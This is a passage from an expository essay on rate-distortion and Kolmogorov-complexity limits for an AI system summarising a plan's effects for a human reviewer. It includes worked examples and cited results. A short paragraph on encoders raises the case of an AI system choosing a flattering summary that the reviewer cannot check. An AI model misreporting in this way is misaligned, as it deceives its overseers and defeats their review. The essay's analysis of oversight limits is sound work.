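3. A random reproduction falls within D of a typical record with a probability of about 2^(−nR(D)). A list somewhat longer than 2^(nR(D)) therefore almost certainly contains one that is close enough.

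Kostina and Verdú (2011), in *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime*, give the exact expected failure rate of such lists. If P is the probability that one random reproduction is close enough to a particular record, all M reproductions in the list miss that record with probability (1 − P)^M, and averaging this over records gives the expected failure rate. At least one list must have a failure rate no higher than this average, though the argument does not show which one.

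### A million yes-or-no effects

For independent entries that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, a short argument gives R(D). Let Z be 1 where the reproduction is wrong and 0 where it is right. Anyone who has the reproduction and Z can correct every error, so the uncertainty about X that remains given X̂ equals the uncertainty about Z given X̂. This is at most the entropy of Z. And since Z equals 1 with probability at most D, its entropy is at most

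H(D) = D log₂(1/D) + (1 − D) log₂(1/(1 − D))

for D up to one half. The mutual information is therefore at least 1 − H(D). It equals this value when errors occur with probability D independently of the reproduction, and a test channel with that property exists. Hence

R(D) = 1 − H(D).

The table applies the formula to a million households, each with an even chance of losing power. The middle column shows how many bits a simpler method needs, in which the AI system reports some entries exactly and the reviewer guesses the rest.

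| Share of entries wrong | Bits if the reviewer guesses the rest | Fewest bits possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 980,000 | 919,000 |
| 10% | 800,000 | 531,000 |
| 25% | 500,000 | 189,000 |
| 41% | 180,000 | 24,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* show that, at half the original length, the best code gets 11 per cent of entries wrong and guessing gets 25 per cent wrong.

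The first permitted errors save the most bits. Raising the error rate from zero to 1 per cent saves about eight bits per wrong entry, while raising it from 10 to 25 per cent saves a little over two per additional wrong entry. Even so, a one-page summary of 24,000 bits would leave about 41 per cent of the entries wrong, which is not much better than tossing a coin for each household. In the best code, the errors are independent of the reproduced entries, so nothing in the summary marks which entries are doubtful. A reviewer who looks up one household in the 531,000-bit summary gets a wrong answer with probability 10 per cent.

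If each entry is 1 with probability p, where p is below one half, the same argument gives R(D) = H(p) − H(D) for D up to p, and zero beyond that. For the equipment failures that cut off 1 per cent of households, the rate is already zero at an error of 1 per cent, because "no household loses power" is right about the other 99 per cent. Halving the error to 0.5 per cent takes about 35,000 bits. By Krishnamachari's formula for the best reproduction, the reviewer would then see about 5,050 outages instead of the actual 10,000 or so, and about 25 of those shown would be false alarms. The code leaves out nearly half of the outages because Hamming distortion gives a missed outage the same weight as a false alarm. That makes it a poor choice of measure if the rare entries are the harmful ones.

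### Numerical outcomes

Many effects are quantities, such as the change in each household's annual electricity bill. The standard model treats them as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ², and measures distortion by the average squared error D. Then

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

for D below σ², and zero otherwise. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of £80. A summary with a typical (root-mean-square) error of £10 needs three bits per household, or three million bits in all. For an error of £5 it needs four bits per household, and each further bit halves the error again. No finite number of bits gives the exact values. With no summary at all, the reviewer can assume the average change for everyone, which has a typical error of £80.

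According to a theorem in the MIT notes, no distribution with the same variance needs more bits than the Gaussian for the same squared error, and some need far fewer. Suppose that 99 per cent of bills do not change and the rest rise or fall by £800 with equal probability. The standard deviation is again £80, but an exact record takes only about 91,000 bits. A plan with a few large effects can therefore take far fewer bits to describe than a plan with many moderate ones.

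### Summaries that state probabilities

A summary can also give probabilities, such as "each household has a 1 per cent chance of losing power". The reproduction is then a probability distribution q, and a common distortion measure is logarithmic loss,

d(x, q) = log₂(1/q(x)),

where x is what actually happens. The loss measures surprise in bits. It is one bit if the summary gave the outcome a probability of one half, three bits for one eighth, and infinite if the summary ruled the outcome out. Courtade and Weissman (2011), in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss*, note that researchers in learning and prediction use this penalty widely.

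They also prove that the average loss is at least the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has the summary. The two are equal when the stated probabilities are the correct ones given the summary. If the average loss is at most D, the remaining uncertainty is too, so the summary must reveal at least H(X) − D bits. The AI system can reach this limit by reporting some entries exactly and giving only the overall probability for the others. Hence

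R(D) = H(X) − D, for D between 0 and H(X).

Each bit of summary therefore removes one bit of surprise on average. Giving exact answers for only half the households wasted many bits under Hamming distortion, where the reviewer had to guess the rest. The same method is optimal under logarithmic loss, because the reviewer can see which entries are uncertain and does not have to guess. In the grid example with independent failures, the statement about a 1 per cent chance leaves about 81,000 bits of surprise, and a further page of 24,000 bits can at best reduce that to 57,000.

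*Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) shows that every compression problem of this kind with fixed-length summaries has a counterpart under logarithmic loss with the same optimal codes. It also shows that when entries are independent and the first summary gives probabilities, sending the summary in stages takes no extra bits in the long run. A reviewer could therefore start with a page of probabilities and ask for more detail later.

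### Computing the curve

Most combinations of source and distortion measure have no simple formula for R(D). In 1972 Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently found an algorithm that computes the curve for any finite set of symbols and any table of distortions. The algorithm takes a number λ, the penalty in bits for each unit of distortion.

1. Start with a guess q(x̂) at how often each reproduction symbol occurs, such as equal probabilities.
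2. For each source symbol x, multiply q(x̂) by 2^(−λd(x, x̂)) and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives a test channel that favours reproductions close to x.
3. Work out how often each reproduction symbol occurs when the source passes through this test channel, and use these frequencies as the new q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing.

The final test channel's distortion D and mutual information R(D) give one point on the curve, and other values of λ give the other points. For example, suppose entries are 1 with probability 0.3, and λ is chosen so that each error multiplies a probability by 1/9. The share of 1s in the reproduction starts at 0.5, falls to 0.34, 0.285 and 0.264 in the first three rounds, and converges to 0.25. At that limit, 10 per cent of entries are wrong and the rate is 0.412 bits, which equals H(0.3) − H(0.1). Krishnamachari reports that such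 calculations usually reach the limit of a computer's precision within 20 to 50 rounds.

A reviewer who thinks a missed outage is ten times as bad as a false alarm can put those numbers in the table and get a new curve. This is easy when the entries are independent, because the table covers only one entry at a time. If the entries depend on one another in arbitrary ways, the table needs a row for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible records.

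### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the source's probabilities to be known. For a new kind of plan, they must come from the world model or from the reviewer's own uncertainty. If the world is deterministic and the reviewer has the plan and the model, the record is not random, so R(D) is zero for every D, even if the reviewer has not computed the record. To get a useful rate, the analyst must treat effects that the reviewer cannot work out as if they were random, which is a modelling choice.

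*A Universal Random Coding Ensemble for Sample-wise Lossy Compression* (2022) describes the theory of lossy compression for unknown sources as less developed than its counterpart for exact compression. *Single-Shot Compression for Hypothesis Testing* (2021) describes a method by Yanina Shkel and colleagues for a source that follows one of two known distributions. The method designs the code for a compromise distribution, chosen to make the larger of its mismatches with those two as small as possible. An AI system and a reviewer could use the same approach if they were unsure which of two world models was right.

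The theorem guarantees good codes only for records with many independent entries, and it limits only the average error. A code that reproduces 80 per cent of records perfectly and gets half the entries wrong in the rest has an average error of 10 per cent. A code that gets a tenth of the entries wrong in every record has the same average error, but a reviewer might find one code far more acceptable than the other.

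An accurate summary also requires an encoder that aims for accuracy. Kostina and Verdú note that, for a fixed list of reproductions, the best encoder picks the one closest to the record. An AI system could instead pick a more flattering one to win approval, and a reviewer who never sees the record cannot calculate the distortion. The lower limit on length still holds, since no choice of summaries brings the average error down to D at a rate below R(D). But a summary at that rate is only assured to be accurate if the encoder is trying to make it so.

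The same guarantee also depends on unlimited computation. Shannon's list for a 10 per cent error has more than 2^531,000 entries, which no physical computer could store or search. An AI system therefore has to use a more structured code, which may need more bits.

A reader's mistakes also limit what a summary can convey. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components*, study receivers built from faulty hardware. If all the relevant information must pass through the faulty parts, distortion D is achievable only if both the channel and those parts can carry the information it requires. Treating a tired reviewer as faulty hardware is a crude model, but it implies that a longer summary stops helping once it delivers more information than the reviewer can process.

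### One plan, one outcome

An obvious objection is that Shannon's theorem concerns long-run averages, whereas a plan goes ahead once. Part of the answer is that the theorem counts the entries in a record, and one plan can have a million of them. Kostina and Verdú calculate what a finite record costs. They require the distortion to exceed D with probability at most ε, a stricter condition than a limit on the average. For n independent entries, the number of bits needed is approximately

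nR(D) + √(nV) Q⁻¹(ε).

Here V, the dispersion, measures how much entries vary in how hard they are to describe. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability ε, which is about 2.33 for ε = 1 per cent.

For fair coin tosses, every entry is equally hard to describe, so V is zero and the description needs only about ½ log₂ n bits beyond Shannon's limit. For a million households that is ten bits, give or take a constant. For independent failures with a probability of 1 per cent, cutting the error to 0.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence adds about 1,500 bits to the 35,000. Tan (2026), in *Third-Order Asymptotics for Fixed-Length Lossy Compression of Discrete Memoryless Sources*, proves that the next term in the formula is also ½ log₂ n, up to a constant, for every source with independent entries and finitely many symbols.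 The number of bits needed to describe a million independent effects is therefore very close to Shannon's limit.

A summary of only a few effects does not reach Shannon's limit. In Krishnamachari's example with three entries, each 1 with probability 0.3, the best code with four possible summaries uses 0.667 bits per entry and gets 8.1 per cent of entries wrong. Shannon's limit for that error rate is 0.475 bits per entry. With a single household and an even chance of an outage, a summary uses either no bits, with a 50 per cent chance of error, or one bit, with no error.

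Effects with a common cause also behave like a few effects, however many households they touch. If the only uncertainty is whether a storm cuts off 300,000 households, and the probability is one half, one bit gives the exact record. Without that bit, a reviewer who assumes there is no storm has an average error of 15 per cent, but the actual error is either zero or 30 per cent. Shannon's lower limit still holds if one treats the whole record as a single random object. Kostina and Verdú prove further "one-shot" bounds of this kind on the probability that the error exceeds the permitted level. These bounds apply to any source and do not require long blocks or independent entries.

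In these results, the failure probability ε refers to all the records the source might have produced, not to the particular plan under review, and the summary need not show whether this record is one of the failures. When the length of the summary can vary, the encoder may even use failures to shorten the average summary. *Variable-length compression allowing errors* (Kostina, Polyanskiy and Verdú, 2014) shows that, for long records, allowing a failure probability of ε reduces the average length to about 1 − ε times its error-free value. The saving comes from not describing accurately the records that would need the longest descriptions, which are the least probable ones and may be the ones a reviewer needs to hear about.

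For Hamming distortion, Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove a guarantee that assumes nothing about the source. A list of reproductions can cover every possible record of n zeros and ones to within distortion D, and the list is longer than the minimum by at most a factor polynomial in n. Identifying an entry in the list therefore takes at most a constant multiple of log₂ n extra bits. With this small addition, a summary of 531,000 bits can keep the error to 10 per cent for any record of a million entries, whether or not its effects are independent and however rarely such a plan occurs. This is an upper limit, and many records need much less. The all-zero record can be described in a few words, but Shannon's R(D) is the same for that record as for any other because it is a property of the source.

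## The loss in a single case: algorithmic rate-distortion

A reviewer with one plan to judge needs a curve for that plan's record, not for a source. The individual rate-distortion function supplies one by using Kolmogorov complexity as the rate:

r_x(δ) = min { K(x̂) : d(x, x̂) ≤ δ }.

The algorithmic rate-distortion function gives the length in bits of the shortest description of any reproduction x̂ within distortion δ of the record x. This definition uses no probabilities. Vereshchagin and Vitanyi credit the idea to Yang and Shen in *On Algorithmic Rate-Distortion Function*. Earlier work had shown that a record drawn from a source with independent entries almost always has a curve close to Shannon's. Vereshchagin and Vitanyi point out that such records are typical noise, whereas people mostly compress structured things such as pictures and music, which can have very different curves.

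Under Hamming distortion, only x itself has distortion zero, so the curve starts at K(x) and can only fall as δ grows. For the all-zero record, the curve is close to zero throughout. For a million fair coin tosses, it almost certainly follows Shannon's 1 − H(δ) bits per entry. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi add a version that uses K(x̂|y) as the rate for a receiver with background knowledge y. For a reviewer who shares a deterministic world model, the curve for the grid record therefore never exceeds about 40,000 bits, the length of the plan. Like K, the function does not count the time needed to turn the description into the reproduction.

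### Distortion balls

All the records within distortion δ of x̂ form a *distortion ball* with centre x̂ and radius δ. A reviewer who has x̂ and knows δ can conclude only that the true record x is somewhere in this ball. If the ball contains 2^l records, identifying x takes another l bits. The distortion measure determines which records are in the ball, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi work with three such measures.

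- **List distortion.** The summary is a list of possible records that includes x, and the distortion is the logarithm of the list's length. "Exactly 10,000 households lose power" is such a summary. It leaves about 2^81,000 possible records, so its distortion is about 81,000 bits.
- **Hamming distortion.** The ball contains every record that differs from x̂ in at most a share δ of its entries. For a million entries and δ = 10 per cent, that is about 2^469,000 records.
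- **Euclidean distortion.** The record is the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1, and the distortion is the distance between two such numbers, so a ball is an interval. This suits a single quantity, such as the share of a budget that a plan uses up, where an error in the first binary digit matters far more than one in the twentieth.

The size of the ball sets a lower and an upper limit on the curve. A summary followed by the position of x in the ball is an exact description of x, so the summary needs at least K(x) − l bits. Covering lists like the one for Hamming distortion exist for all three measures and contain about 2^(n−l) balls, so n − l bits are always enough. Both limits hold up to a small multiple of log₂ n, where log₂ n is about 20 for a million entries. (Vereshchagin and Vitányi use a variant of K whose programs need not mark their own ends, but this changes only the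 logarithmic terms.) The limits differ by n − K(x) bits, so they coincide and fix the curve only when the record is incompressible.

### Nearly every permitted shape occurs

Within that gap, the steepness of the curve is also limited. Halving the size of the ball can lengthen the summary by at most about one bit, because the summary can describe the larger ball and then specify which half-sized ball contains x. A permitted curve therefore starts at K(x) for a ball with one member, never rises as the ball grows, falls by at most about one bit per doubling, and ends near zero when the ball contains every record.

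Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that every string's curve has this form, and that for every curve of this form, some string's curve is close to it. The match cannot be exact, since there are far more permitted curves than strings. About 2^n/√n permitted curves start at n/2, but at most about 2^(n/2) strings have that complexity. To find a string for a given curve, they use a search that gives no signal when it has finished.

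1. Choose about √(n/log n) checkpoints along the target curve, which makes roughly 220 for a million entries.
2. Run all programs side by side. Whenever one of them turns out to describe a ball in fewer bits than the target allows for a ball of that size, forbid that ball. Most records escape all the forbidden balls.
3. For each checkpoint, keep a ball of the right size, chosen so that all these balls together share plenty of records that are still free. Replace a ball when newly forbidden ones have used up too many of the records they share.
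4. Replacements are rare enough that their number, together with a little other information, identifies the final ball in about as many bits as the target allows.

Any free record that lies in all the final balls then follows the target curve. No one can tell when the last replacement has happened, so the search proves that such records exist but gives no way to produce one.

### A curve with a flat stretch

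Vereshchagin and Vitányi give an example for Hamming distortion whose curve is flat between errors of 1/6 and 1/3. Its values for a million households are below, alongside those of a typical coin-toss record.

| Share of entries wrong | Bits for this record | Bits for a coin-toss record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 732,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/10 | 263,000 | 531,000 |
| 1/6 | 82,000 | 350,000 |
| 1/4 | 82,000 | 189,000 |
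| 1/3 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| 2/5 | 29,000 | 29,000 |

The flat level is n(1 − H(1/3)). The published formula for this segment has a misprint that would put it at the height of the exact record, but the accompanying text gives the right value. Such a record could arise if someone took a pattern that needs 82,000 bits to describe and has no useful coarser version, then flipped one entry in six at random. Describing the flips exactly takes another 650,000 bits, for a total of 732,000.

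For a reviewer asking for a longer summary, the flat stretch is a sudden drop in error, which Shannon's curve for coin tosses doesn't have. Lengthening the summary by a page of 24,000 bits, from 58,000 to 82,000, lowers the error only from 36 to 33 per cent. Adding slightly more bits then roughly halves the error to 17 per cent, and another full page lowers it only to about 16. A reviewer who stopped asking for detail because the last page had added so little could stop just before the drop.

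These figures have an error of order √(n log n). For a million entries, √(n log₂ n) is about 4,500 bits, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. The covering argument in the proof suggests a constant of at least four for Hamming distortion, which would make the error at least 18,000 bits. That is a fifth of the flat level, but small compared with the 268,000-bit difference between the two records at an error of 1/6.

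### Averaging brings back Shannon's curve

Most of this variety disappears when r_x(δ) is averaged over a source. Vereshchagin and Vitányi compare the average of r_x(δ) with the length of the shortest fixed-length code that keeps the average distortion within δ. The average exceeds the code's length by at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the source and the code's parameters, which is negligible per entry for long records. The code is not much longer than the average if the source's typical records are all about equally probable, as they are when entries are independent.

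If that condition fails, the average can be misleading. Suppose that a mild winter leaves every household with power, a harsh one produces a record as random as a million fair coin tosses, and the two are equally likely. If each summary is as short as its own record permits, exact summaries average about 500,000 bits. But none is close to that length, because half take a few dozen bits and half take a million. A fixed-length code needs a million bits for every summary.

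### What the shortest summary keeps

Shannon's formula minimizes the information that the reproduction shares with the record. For a single record, a reproduction can take more bits to describe than this shared information, since it can also contain details unrelated to the record. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that such details are never needed to meet a distortion limit. If some x̂ takes 400,000 bits to describe, and 300,000 of them have nothing to do with x, then another reproduction meets the same limit with only about 100,000 bits.

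The proof relies on the fact that irrelevant details could have been different. If 300,000 bits of x̂ are unrelated to x, then about 2^300,000 reproductions of similar complexity would have worked equally well, and one of them must be simple. The proof shows this with a game in which Alice names fewer than 2^k balls, one at a time. After each move, Bob may mark some of the balls named so far, and he must ensure that every record in at least 2^m of them is also in a marked ball. Bob can do this with about 2^(k−m) marks, so k − m bits, plus a logarithmic term, are enough to identify a marked ball that contains x.

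A short summary might still leave out the wrong things. To measure this, Vereshchagin and Vitányi use the *randomness deficiency* of x in a ball B,

log₂|B| − K(x|B).

If x is a typical member of the ball, picking it out takes the full log₂|B| bits and the deficiency is close to zero. If x has some regularity that most members lack, a program can use it to pick out x with fewer bits, so a large deficiency means that the summary leaves out a pattern in x. They prove that, of all the balls of a given size that contain x, the one with the shortest description also has the smallest deficiency, up to a logarithmic term. So the shortest summary at a given level of error also leaves out the least pattern. They had not expected this to hold for distortion measures in general.

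Here, "pattern" means only a property that is simple to describe and that nearly all members of the ball share. An outage at one particular house with a ventilator is not a pattern, so the best summary may drop it as noise. At low rates, even the best summary also misses some real patterns. It captures them all once its length plus log₂|B| falls to K(x), at which point it is a *sufficient statistic*. In the flat example, the 82,000-bit summary with an error of 1/6 is sufficient, since 82,000 and 650,000 add up to 732,000. The extra bits in a longer summary would only reproduce individual random flips.

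### Removing noise by compression

These results suggest a way to clean up noisy data. One finds the simplest reproduction within distortion δ, checks whether it is a sufficient statistic, and repeats with larger values of δ until the check fails. The last reproduction that passes is the *minimal* sufficient statistic, which keeps all the pattern and as little noise as possible. If the data are a simple object plus random noise, this works with high probability, but it requires computing K.

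De Rooij and Vitányi used an ordinary compressor, similar to bzip2, in place of K. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best, searched for good reproductions for days or weeks at a time. In the clearest test, they took a black-and-white picture of a cross, 64 pixels by 64, and inverted 377 of its 4,096 pixels. The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. The minimal sufficient statistic took 260 bits and differed from the original cross in only three pixels. A simple filter that inverts any pixel that differs from most of its neighbours left 40 pixels wrong, nearly all along the edges of the cross.

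The table gives the results of all four tests with added noise. Error means the number of wrong pixels for the cross, the Euclidean distance from the original for the mouse and the wave, and the number of single-character edits for the text.

| Object | Error with noise | Error after cleaning | Length of the cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 377 | 3 | 260 bits |
| Small grey picture of a mouse | 392 | 337 | 1,970 bits |
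| Sine wave of 256 values | 209 | 60 | 100 bits |
| Passage by Oscar Wilde | 68 | 46 | 1,902 bits |

The method removed too much from the mouse. Another candidate, of 3,354 bits, was closer to the original, at a distance of 272. The cleaned sine wave consists of three straight lines because the compressor cannot represent a sine function. With enough data, using true Kolmogorov complexity would have recovered the function. The compressor also needed 2,736 bits for the noise in the cross, when 1,810 would have been enough. The experiments therefore support the idea for small, simple objects, but they provide little evidence of how close a compressor comes to K for something as complicated as a plan's effects.

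The Wilde test is the closest to a written summary. The compressor had the rest of the novel's first two chapters as background knowledge, and it corrected 26 of the 68 errors. It changed another 22 into different errors, often other English words. "Learned", which the noise had turned into "JeaFned", came out as "yearned", and "course" became "core". Common words take few bits to encode, so a method that selects short descriptions will sometimes replace an odd passage with a fluent but incorrect one. More background knowledge did not always improve compression. With the whole novel available, the original passage shrank from 1,746 bits to 1,514, but the corrupted one grew from 3,235 to 3,366.

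A fifth test used the mouse picture without noise and showed the order in which detail appears as the summary grows. At 163 bits, the summary shows only light and dark areas. The oval of the body appears at 438 bits, a hint of the eyes at 977 and the paws at 1,243. The exact picture takes 7,995 bits, and de Rooij and Vitányi saw its quality deteriorate significantly only after they had discarded more than half of those bits.

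### The structure function and sophistication

Kolmogorov had studied the case of list distortion in the 1970s. His *structure function* fixes the length of the summary at k bits and gives the size of the shortest list it can specify:

h_x(k) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ k }.

If a list S is a sufficient statistic, K(S) + log₂|S| is close to K(x). The *sophistication* of x is the complexity of the simplest such list. Like depth, sophistication is defined relative to a significance level, in this case the number of bits by which the sum may exceed K(x). Semenov and colleagues report that Koppel, who introduced the term, described sophistication as "the minimal amount of planning" behind a string. Coin tosses have almost none, because "all records of a million entries" is already a sufficient list. Independent equipment failures have hardly more, because the list only has to specify how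 many households lose power.

Bédard (2020) examines the other extreme, *antistochastic* strings, in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*. A record of this kind might have a million entries and a complexity of 500,000 bits. A summary shorter than about 500,000 bits can do no better than quote some of the entries, and each bit of it removes one bit of uncertainty. Once the summary reaches about 500,000 bits, it can specify the entire record. Alexey Milovanov proved that any 500,000 entries of such a string, with a few extra bits of information, are enough to recover the rest. No short summary can give the gist of a record like this. But in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes and colleagues note a general belief that such strings are unlikely to occur in any statistical experiment.

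They also show that sophistication can be unstable. For some strings, raising the significance level from c to c plus a multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. For a record of a million entries, this tiny change in significance level would reduce the sophistication from over 750,000 bits to under 250,000. Sophistication is therefore better treated as a curve than as a single number.

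*Effective complexity*, from Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, replaces the list with a probability distribution. It is the complexity of the simplest distribution that meets two conditions: x is a typical outcome of it, and its complexity plus its entropy is close to K(x). For a record of equipment failures, "Each household has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing power" is such a distribution. Antunes and colleagues report that effective complexity and sophistication agree up to logarithmic terms.

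Sophistication can be the wrong length for a summary, even though it is meant to count all the structure and none of the noise. The grid plan is an example. Suppose the reviewer has the world model, and the 40,000-bit plan is the shortest description of the record it produces. Let S be the list of all records the model produces when it runs each 40,000-bit text as a plan, for a fixed time.

1. Given the model, S takes only a few dozen bits to describe.
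2. S has at most 2^40,000 members, and x is one of them.
3. The two parts together therefore take hardly more than 40,000 bits, which is the complexity of x for this reviewer, so S is a sufficient statistic.

The record therefore has a sophistication of a few dozen bits relative to the world model, and the corresponding summary amounts to "the result of some plan of this length". Sophistication counts the choice of this plan over every other as noise, but that choice is what the reviewer has to judge.

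### Why sophistication matches depth only at enormous running times

Sophistication is measured in bits and logical depth in steps, but the *busy beaver function* B(k) can be used to put them on a common scale. B(k) is the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits. Its inverse converts a running time into the length, in bits, of the shortest program that runs at least that long and then halts. Antunes and colleagues prove that the inverse busy beaver value of a string's depth equals its sophistication, up to a multiple of log₂ n in both the values and the significance level.

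In one direction, suppose x has a sufficient model of s bits, which is a program that halts on every input and produces x from one of them. Given the model and the length of that input, a computer can run the model on every input of that length and find the longest running time. A program of about s bits can therefore run at least as long as the model takes to produce x, so the depth of x is at most about B(s).

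The other direction starts from a nearly shortest program for x, of k bits, that finishes within B(s) steps.

1. Run all programs of k bits and list their outputs in the order in which the programs halt. Insert a marker in the list whenever a program of s bits halts.
2. Since x appears within B(s) steps, it comes before the last marker, and so lies in a segment between two markers or before the first one.
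3. There are at most 2^s markers, so it takes about s bits to say which segment this is.
4. If the segment has 2^l members, there can be at most 2^(k−l) segments of that size or larger, so k − l bits are also enough to identify it. Another l bits give the position of x within it, which makes k bits in total.

So the segment is a sufficient list of complexity at most about s. Semenov and colleagues describe a more general result of this kind, in which three curves agree up to logarithmic terms. One comes from the structure function, one from randomness deficiency, and one from the number of bits by which K^t(x) exceeds K(x) when the time limit t is B(k).

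The equivalence depends on measuring time very coarsely. Semenov and colleagues explain that results about realistic time limits depend on the type of computer and run into open problems such as P versus NP. Both difficulties disappear at "astronomically large" limits. B grows so fast that, for any computable function f, a few more bits of program are enough to raise the running time from B(k) to at least f(B(k)). Bédard can therefore ignore an exponential slowdown in the proofs, though it would make any actual computation impractical.

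For example, "count to 2^1,000,000 and stop" is a program of a few dozen bits, so a wait of 2^1,000,000 steps counts as a few dozen bits on the busy beaver scale, hardly more than a wait of one second. This difference can fall within the theorem's margin of error, which is a multiple of 20 bits for a million entries. Sophistication also cannot be much greater than K(x), so it is close to zero both for the central column of Rule 30, which takes minutes to compute, and for the halting list, which may take longer than any computer will ever run. Epiplexity, which measures structure relative to a given computing budget, is a response to this problem.

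## When the reviewer's question is known in advance

The rates so far apply to summaries that reproduce the record household by household. A reviewer who only wants to know how many households lose power, or whether the number exceeds some limit, needs far less information. If the AI system has the question before it writes the summary, the question can define the distortion measure.

### Totals and thresholds

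Let f(x) be the correct answer for record x, and let a be the answer that the reviewer takes from the summary. The distortion is

d(x, a) = 0 if a = f(x), and 1 otherwise.

Once the question is known, two records with the same answer are interchangeable, however many entries they differ in. A summary that always gives the right answer needs H(f(X)) bits on average, the entropy of the answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proves that up to that length, every bit of a summary can be a bit of information about the answer.

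Suppose again that a million households each have an independent 50% chance of losing power. The total number of outages has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, and its entropy is about ½ log₂(2πe × 500²), or 11 bits. The table compares this figure with those for other things the reviewer might want to know.

| What the summary must convey | Bits needed on average |
|---|---|
| Every household, exactly | 1,000,000 |
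| Every household, with 10% of entries wrong | 531,000 |
| The exact total | about 11 |
| Whether the total exceeds 500,000 | almost 1 |
| Whether the total exceeds 501,000 | about 0.16 |

The last figure is low because the answer is "no" about 98 per cent of the time. A summary of one plan cannot be 0.16 bits long, but a joint report on hundreds of plans could average close to that per plan. The short answers also leave almost everything else about the record undetermined. About 2^999,990 records have a total of exactly 500,000, and a reviewer who used that total to guess about particular households would be wrong half the time.

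Some questions have many possible answers, such as which of 1,000 districts will have the most outages. For K equally likely answers and a permitted error rate D, the lowest rate is

log₂ K − D log₂(K − 1) − H(D).

For the districts, the formula gives about 10 bits with no errors, 8.5 bits with 10 per cent errors and 4 bits with 50 per cent. Bajić (2025), in *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines*, applies it to computer vision, where a system often needs only a label for a picture. A classifier that reads handwritten digits with 99.44 per cent accuracy can send each digit in four bits, or three digits together in ten bits. The second method uses 3.33 bits per digit, just above the entropy of ten equally likely digits, which is 3.32 bits.

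### Sufficient statistics

A function S of the record is a *sufficient statistic* for a question if, once S is known, the rest of the record carries no further information about the answer. (The algorithmic sufficient statistics of the previous section captured all of a record's patterns, whereas these are relative to one question.) The total number of outages is sufficient for any question about whether that total exceeds a limit, but not for whether the hospital's district loses power. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) defines a sufficient statistic as *minimal* if it can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic. For a single limit, the minimal statistic is the yes-or-no answer to whether the total exceeds it.

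Armstrong proves that an AI system loses nothing by discarding the record and summarizing S alone. The proof replaces any rule for writing a summary M from the full record with a rule that uses only S.

1. Calculate S from the record.
2. Draw a record at random from all those with the same S, in proportion to their probabilities.
3. Summarize that record by the old rule.

The new summary conveys as much about the answer as the old one, because records with the same S imply the same things about the answer. The rate falls by exactly I(M; X|S), the bits that the old summary used to distinguish records with the same S. Armstrong adds that each question needs its own check, and that the exact result does not hold for a statistic that is only approximately sufficient.

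### When the record only hints at the answer

Reviewers often care about something the record does not contain. For example, a list of predicted outages and bills is evidence about whether people will be better off, but does not determine it. *Indirect rate-distortion* theory, which Roland Dobrushin and Boris Tsybakov introduced in 1962, covers this case. Let W be the quantity that matters, X the record, and Ŵ the reviewer's conclusion about W. The AI system sees only X, and the loss d(w, ŵ) compares the conclusion with the true value of W.

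Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1980 how to reduce this problem to Shannon's, even though nobody can calculate the loss from the record. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Characterizing Semantic Information* (Liu, Zhang and Poor, 2021) gives the steps.

1. The summary depends on W only through the record. Once x is fixed, the reviewer's conclusion therefore gives no further information about W, so p(w|x, ŵ) = p(w|x).
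2. Define a modified distortion, the loss that someone with the full record would expect from the conclusion ŵ: d̂(x, ŵ) = Σ p(w|x) d(w, ŵ), summed over w.
3. The average loss is the sum of p(x, ŵ) p(w|x) d(w, ŵ) over all w, x and ŵ. Summing over w first turns it into the average of d̂(X, Ŵ).

Every way of writing summaries therefore has the same average loss under both measures. The lowest rate is the minimum of I(X; Ŵ) subject to the average of d̂ being at most D. This is Shannon's formula with a new distortion measure.

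For example, suppose the record contains a prediction for each household of whether the plan will leave it better off. Both outcomes are equally likely, and each prediction has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The modified distortion is 0.1 when the reviewer's conclusion matches the prediction and 0.9 when it does not. If the summary misreports a share δ of the predictions, the reviewer is wrong about a share 0.1 + 0.8δ of the households. This equals D when δ = (D − 0.1)/0.8, so the rate is 1 − H((D − 0.1)/0.8). Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015), in *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*, give the general version, with p in place of 0.1 and 1 − 2p in place of 0.8.

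| Households the reviewer is wrong about | Bits if predictions are certain | Bits if 10% of predictions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 714,000 | impossible |
| 10% | 531,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 15% | 390,000 | 663,000 |
| 20% | 278,000 | 456,000 |
| 30% | 119,000 | 189,000 |

Each extra bit in the last column also reduces the error less. Going from 20 to 15 per cent takes about 112,000 more bits when the predictions are certain and 207,000 when they are not. Kipnis and colleagues find more generally that the noisier the observations, the less a longer description reduces the error.

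The *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, is a closely related method. It looks for the summary M that carries the most information about W while carrying at most R bits about the record. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) explains that this is essentially indirect rate-distortion with logarithmic loss, so it suits a summary that states probabilities for W. Somebody must still choose W and supply the probabilities that connect it with the record.

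### Loss from uncertainty and loss from brevity

Enttsel and Corlay (2026), in *Model-Aware Rate-Distortion Limits for Task-Oriented Source Coding*, give an example with a single hidden bit. W is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the AI system observes

X = 2W − 1 + Z,

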